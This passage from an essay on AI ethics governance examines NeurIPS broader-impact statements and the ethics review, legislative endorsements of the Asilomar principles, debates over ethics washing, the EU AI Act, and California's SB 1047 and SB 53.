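The statements varied widely in quality and length. The average was 169 words long, the shortest was "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on its GPT-3 model, had 4,337 words. On average, authors used words related to "positive" 4.6 times per statement and words related to "negative" 3.6 times. This measure is crude, but the result fits the authors' incentives, since they had little to gain from dwelling on the harm their work might do. Prunkl and colleagues also note that authors wrote the statements after finishing the research, when it was too late to change the project.

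NeurIPS added an ethics review in the same year. According to the organisers, quoted in Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021), a pool of 22 ethics reviewers assessed 13 papers that had strong technical reviews but raised ethical concerns. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition of changes, such as removing a problematic dataset. The blogger couldn't tell what criteria the organisers had used, and warned of a fine line between enforcing ethics and rejecting papers "because you don't like the outcome or the questions they ask".

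In 2021 the conference replaced the compulsory section with a checklist for authors. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more flexibility in how they discussed it. One question was whether they had discussed potential negative impacts, and "no" was an acceptable answer. Any such discussion now counted towards the page limit, although the organisers raised the limit from eight pages to nine.

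*Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara et al., 2022) found a discussion of societal impact in only 32.9% of that year's papers, down from about 90%. The figures aren't perfectly comparable, because this team searched for phrases such as "societal impact" and may have missed some discussions. But a fall this large suggests that most authors in 2020 wrote a statement because they had to. A change in who wrote the papers is unlikely to explain it, since both sets came from much the same community.

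Authors who discussed impact in 2021 seldom said what to do about it. Of the 231 statements Liu's team read closely, 11% proposed a way to reduce the harm and 2% described one the authors had already put in place.

The ethics review also showed how much enforcement depends on wording. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Samy Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions and that the conference rejected one of them on ethical grounds. As an experiment, two separate committees reviewed 882 of the papers. Reviewers on one committee flagged 23 and those on the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of less than one paper, so the reviewers agreed more than chance would predict, but whether a paper got an ethics review was still largely luck.

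The organisers could check for datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons much more easily than they could assess a paper's likely effect on society. They searched every submission for the datasets' names and found papers that the reviewers had missed.

For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS (2026) still doesn't require a separate section on broader impacts. The rules vary a lot in how firmly they bind authors:

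| What the rules ask of authors | What happens if they don't do it |
| --- | --- |
| Include the checklist | The conference rejects the paper without reviewing it |
| Discuss possible harms, where appropriate | Usually nothing, if the authors answer "no" and explain why |
| Follow the Code of Ethics on matters such as consent, fair pay and privacy | The conference may reject the paper, revoke its publication or inform the authors' institutions |
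| Don't submit research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal | The conference doesn't accept the paper |

Ethics reviewers can't reject a paper themselves, but the program chairs can in extreme cases. Anyone can report a breach of the code to a hotline, including after publication.

*Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing*, a statistics paper from November 2026, answered "No" to the checklist question on broader impacts, explaining that it mentioned a benefit (making statistical results harder to manipulate) but no harms. This is a reasonable answer for work of this kind, and the guidelines allow it. On the Code of Ethics, the paper answered "Yes" and stated only that the research conformed to it, which gives a reviewer nothing to check.

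NeurIPS can therefore make every author fill in the form, but it has much less control over how hard they think about it. Even so, the practice has spread to papers on language processing, where ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Responsible NLP Research checklist* draws largely on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist.

This record is evidence against part of Mittelstadt's argument, because the conference enforced a norm on researchers who had no licence that could be revoked. But the conference can only enforce the norm on people who want to publish there, so a company that releases a model without submitting a paper does not have to fill in the checklist.

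### What outsiders do with a signed text

In 2018 both houses of the California legislature adopted ACR 215, a resolution endorsing all 23 Asilomar principles. Nobody voted against it, and over 60 Assembly members co-authored it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023). The committee wrote this analysis for ACR 96, an almost identical resolution introduced in June 2023.

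Under ACR 96, the legislature would support the principles as "guiding values" for AI development and public policy. The committee thought the principles could help legislators decide about technologies such as facial recognition, but the principles would rarely settle such a question. One forbids AI that would "unreasonably" limit people's liberty, and both the police and their critics could cite it. No organisation had registered support or opposition, probably because the resolution didn't require anyone to do anything.

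Two bills that would have had practical effects did worse that year, stalling in committees that review spending. One would have regulated automated decision tools, and the other would have created a state office for AI. Bills stall for many reasons, including cost, but the contrast fits the rewriting example.

Legislators also made the signers sound more impressive than the Future of Life Institute did. The Institute divides them into AI and robotics researchers and others. In the text of ACR 96 on AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), the others are "leaders in government, industry, and academia". The committee's analysis describes the researchers as almost 1,800 of the world's leading ones. Anyone could sign online, so neither description is reliable.

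The 2023 Pause letter quoted the Asilomar AI Principles, which it called widely endorsed, to argue that advanced AI "should be planned for and managed with commensurate care and resources", and said that nobody was planning at this level. The Future of Life Institute had organised both texts, so the letter wasn't independent support for the principles. But quoting them allowed the letter to hold labs to a standard that some of their leaders, including Demis Hassabis, had accepted six years earlier.

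A lab could still reply that its care was commensurate. The letter therefore needed a more specific demand, the six-month pause, which signers of the principle had no obligation to support.

### Do principles delay laws or prepare for them?

Critics call it "ethics washing" when a company publishes its values but lets product plans and release dates determine what it does. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, describes ethics in such cases as "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint".

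The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) quotes more precise terms. Ethics washing is introducing superficial measures, ethics shopping is choosing a framework to justify what one has already done, and ethics lobbying is using ethics to delay regulation. Lobbying is the most serious charge because it implies the public would be safer if nobody had written the principles.

*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) applies this worry to self-regulation in general and gives the Asilomar list as an example. It calls such principles laudable but often too abstract, and quotes scholar Ben Wagner's warning that ethics has become the "easy" or "soft" option for those unable or unwilling to regulate. Mittelstadt likewise thought companies' declarations gave policymakers a reason not to pass new laws.

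This is plausible, but it is hard to find a law that failed because of a set of principles. American policy documents of the period promoted ethical principles and left much to industry, so principles and weak regulation went together. But a government that didn't want to regulate would probably have left as much to industry without the principles. The same goes for the White House accord of 2026.

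The opposite view is that principles give lawmakers a vocabulary and a first draft. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) notes the complaint that principles are "toothless" but argues that they played a fundamental role in how regulation was developing in the EU and the US. An older example is the DNA guidelines of 1976, which grew out of the statement the scientists approved at Asilomar.

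Events in Europe support both sides. In 2018 the European Commission appointed an expert group, with many members from industry, to write ethics guidelines for AI. One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, had worked on a list of uses that Europe should never allow, including autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. He wrote in *Der Tagesspiegel* in 2019 that industry representatives had pushed to remove the phrase "red lines", and called the result ethics washing.

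Five years later the EU passed its AI Act. The preamble cites the group's guidelines, and the Act bans social scoring, with fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. It doesn't cover military uses, so Metzinger's red line on weapons is still missing. The guidelines didn't prevent a law and probably influenced it, although the Commission might have written much the same law without them. Mittelstadt had said that AI principles could count as a success if they led to a framework with clear duties towards users. The Act goes some way towards that, but it doesn't require companies to put users first, as doctors must put patients first.

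California's SB 1047 is a useful test of how signers respond to a proposed binding version of their commitments. The bill, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to follow a safety plan and hire outside auditors, and would have let the state sue them for breaches. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, although all three had promised in Seoul that May to manage severe risks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, but doesn't require outside audits.

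SB 53 turned one of the Seoul promises into a legal duty, which supports the view that voluntary texts prepare the way for laws. The companies' opposition to SB 1047 fits the charge of ethics washing but doesn't prove it, because a company can sincerely support safety testing and still think a particular bill is badly written. OpenAI said it preferred federal rules. Two signers of the Asilomar list, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, publicly supported SB 1047, so signing principles doesn't commit people to resisting law.

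Anthropic's response was more informative than simple opposition. It listed the amendments it wanted, and after legislators made some of them, it wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Signers who object to every binding version of a principle and never say which one they would accept give people much better reason to suspect ethics washing.
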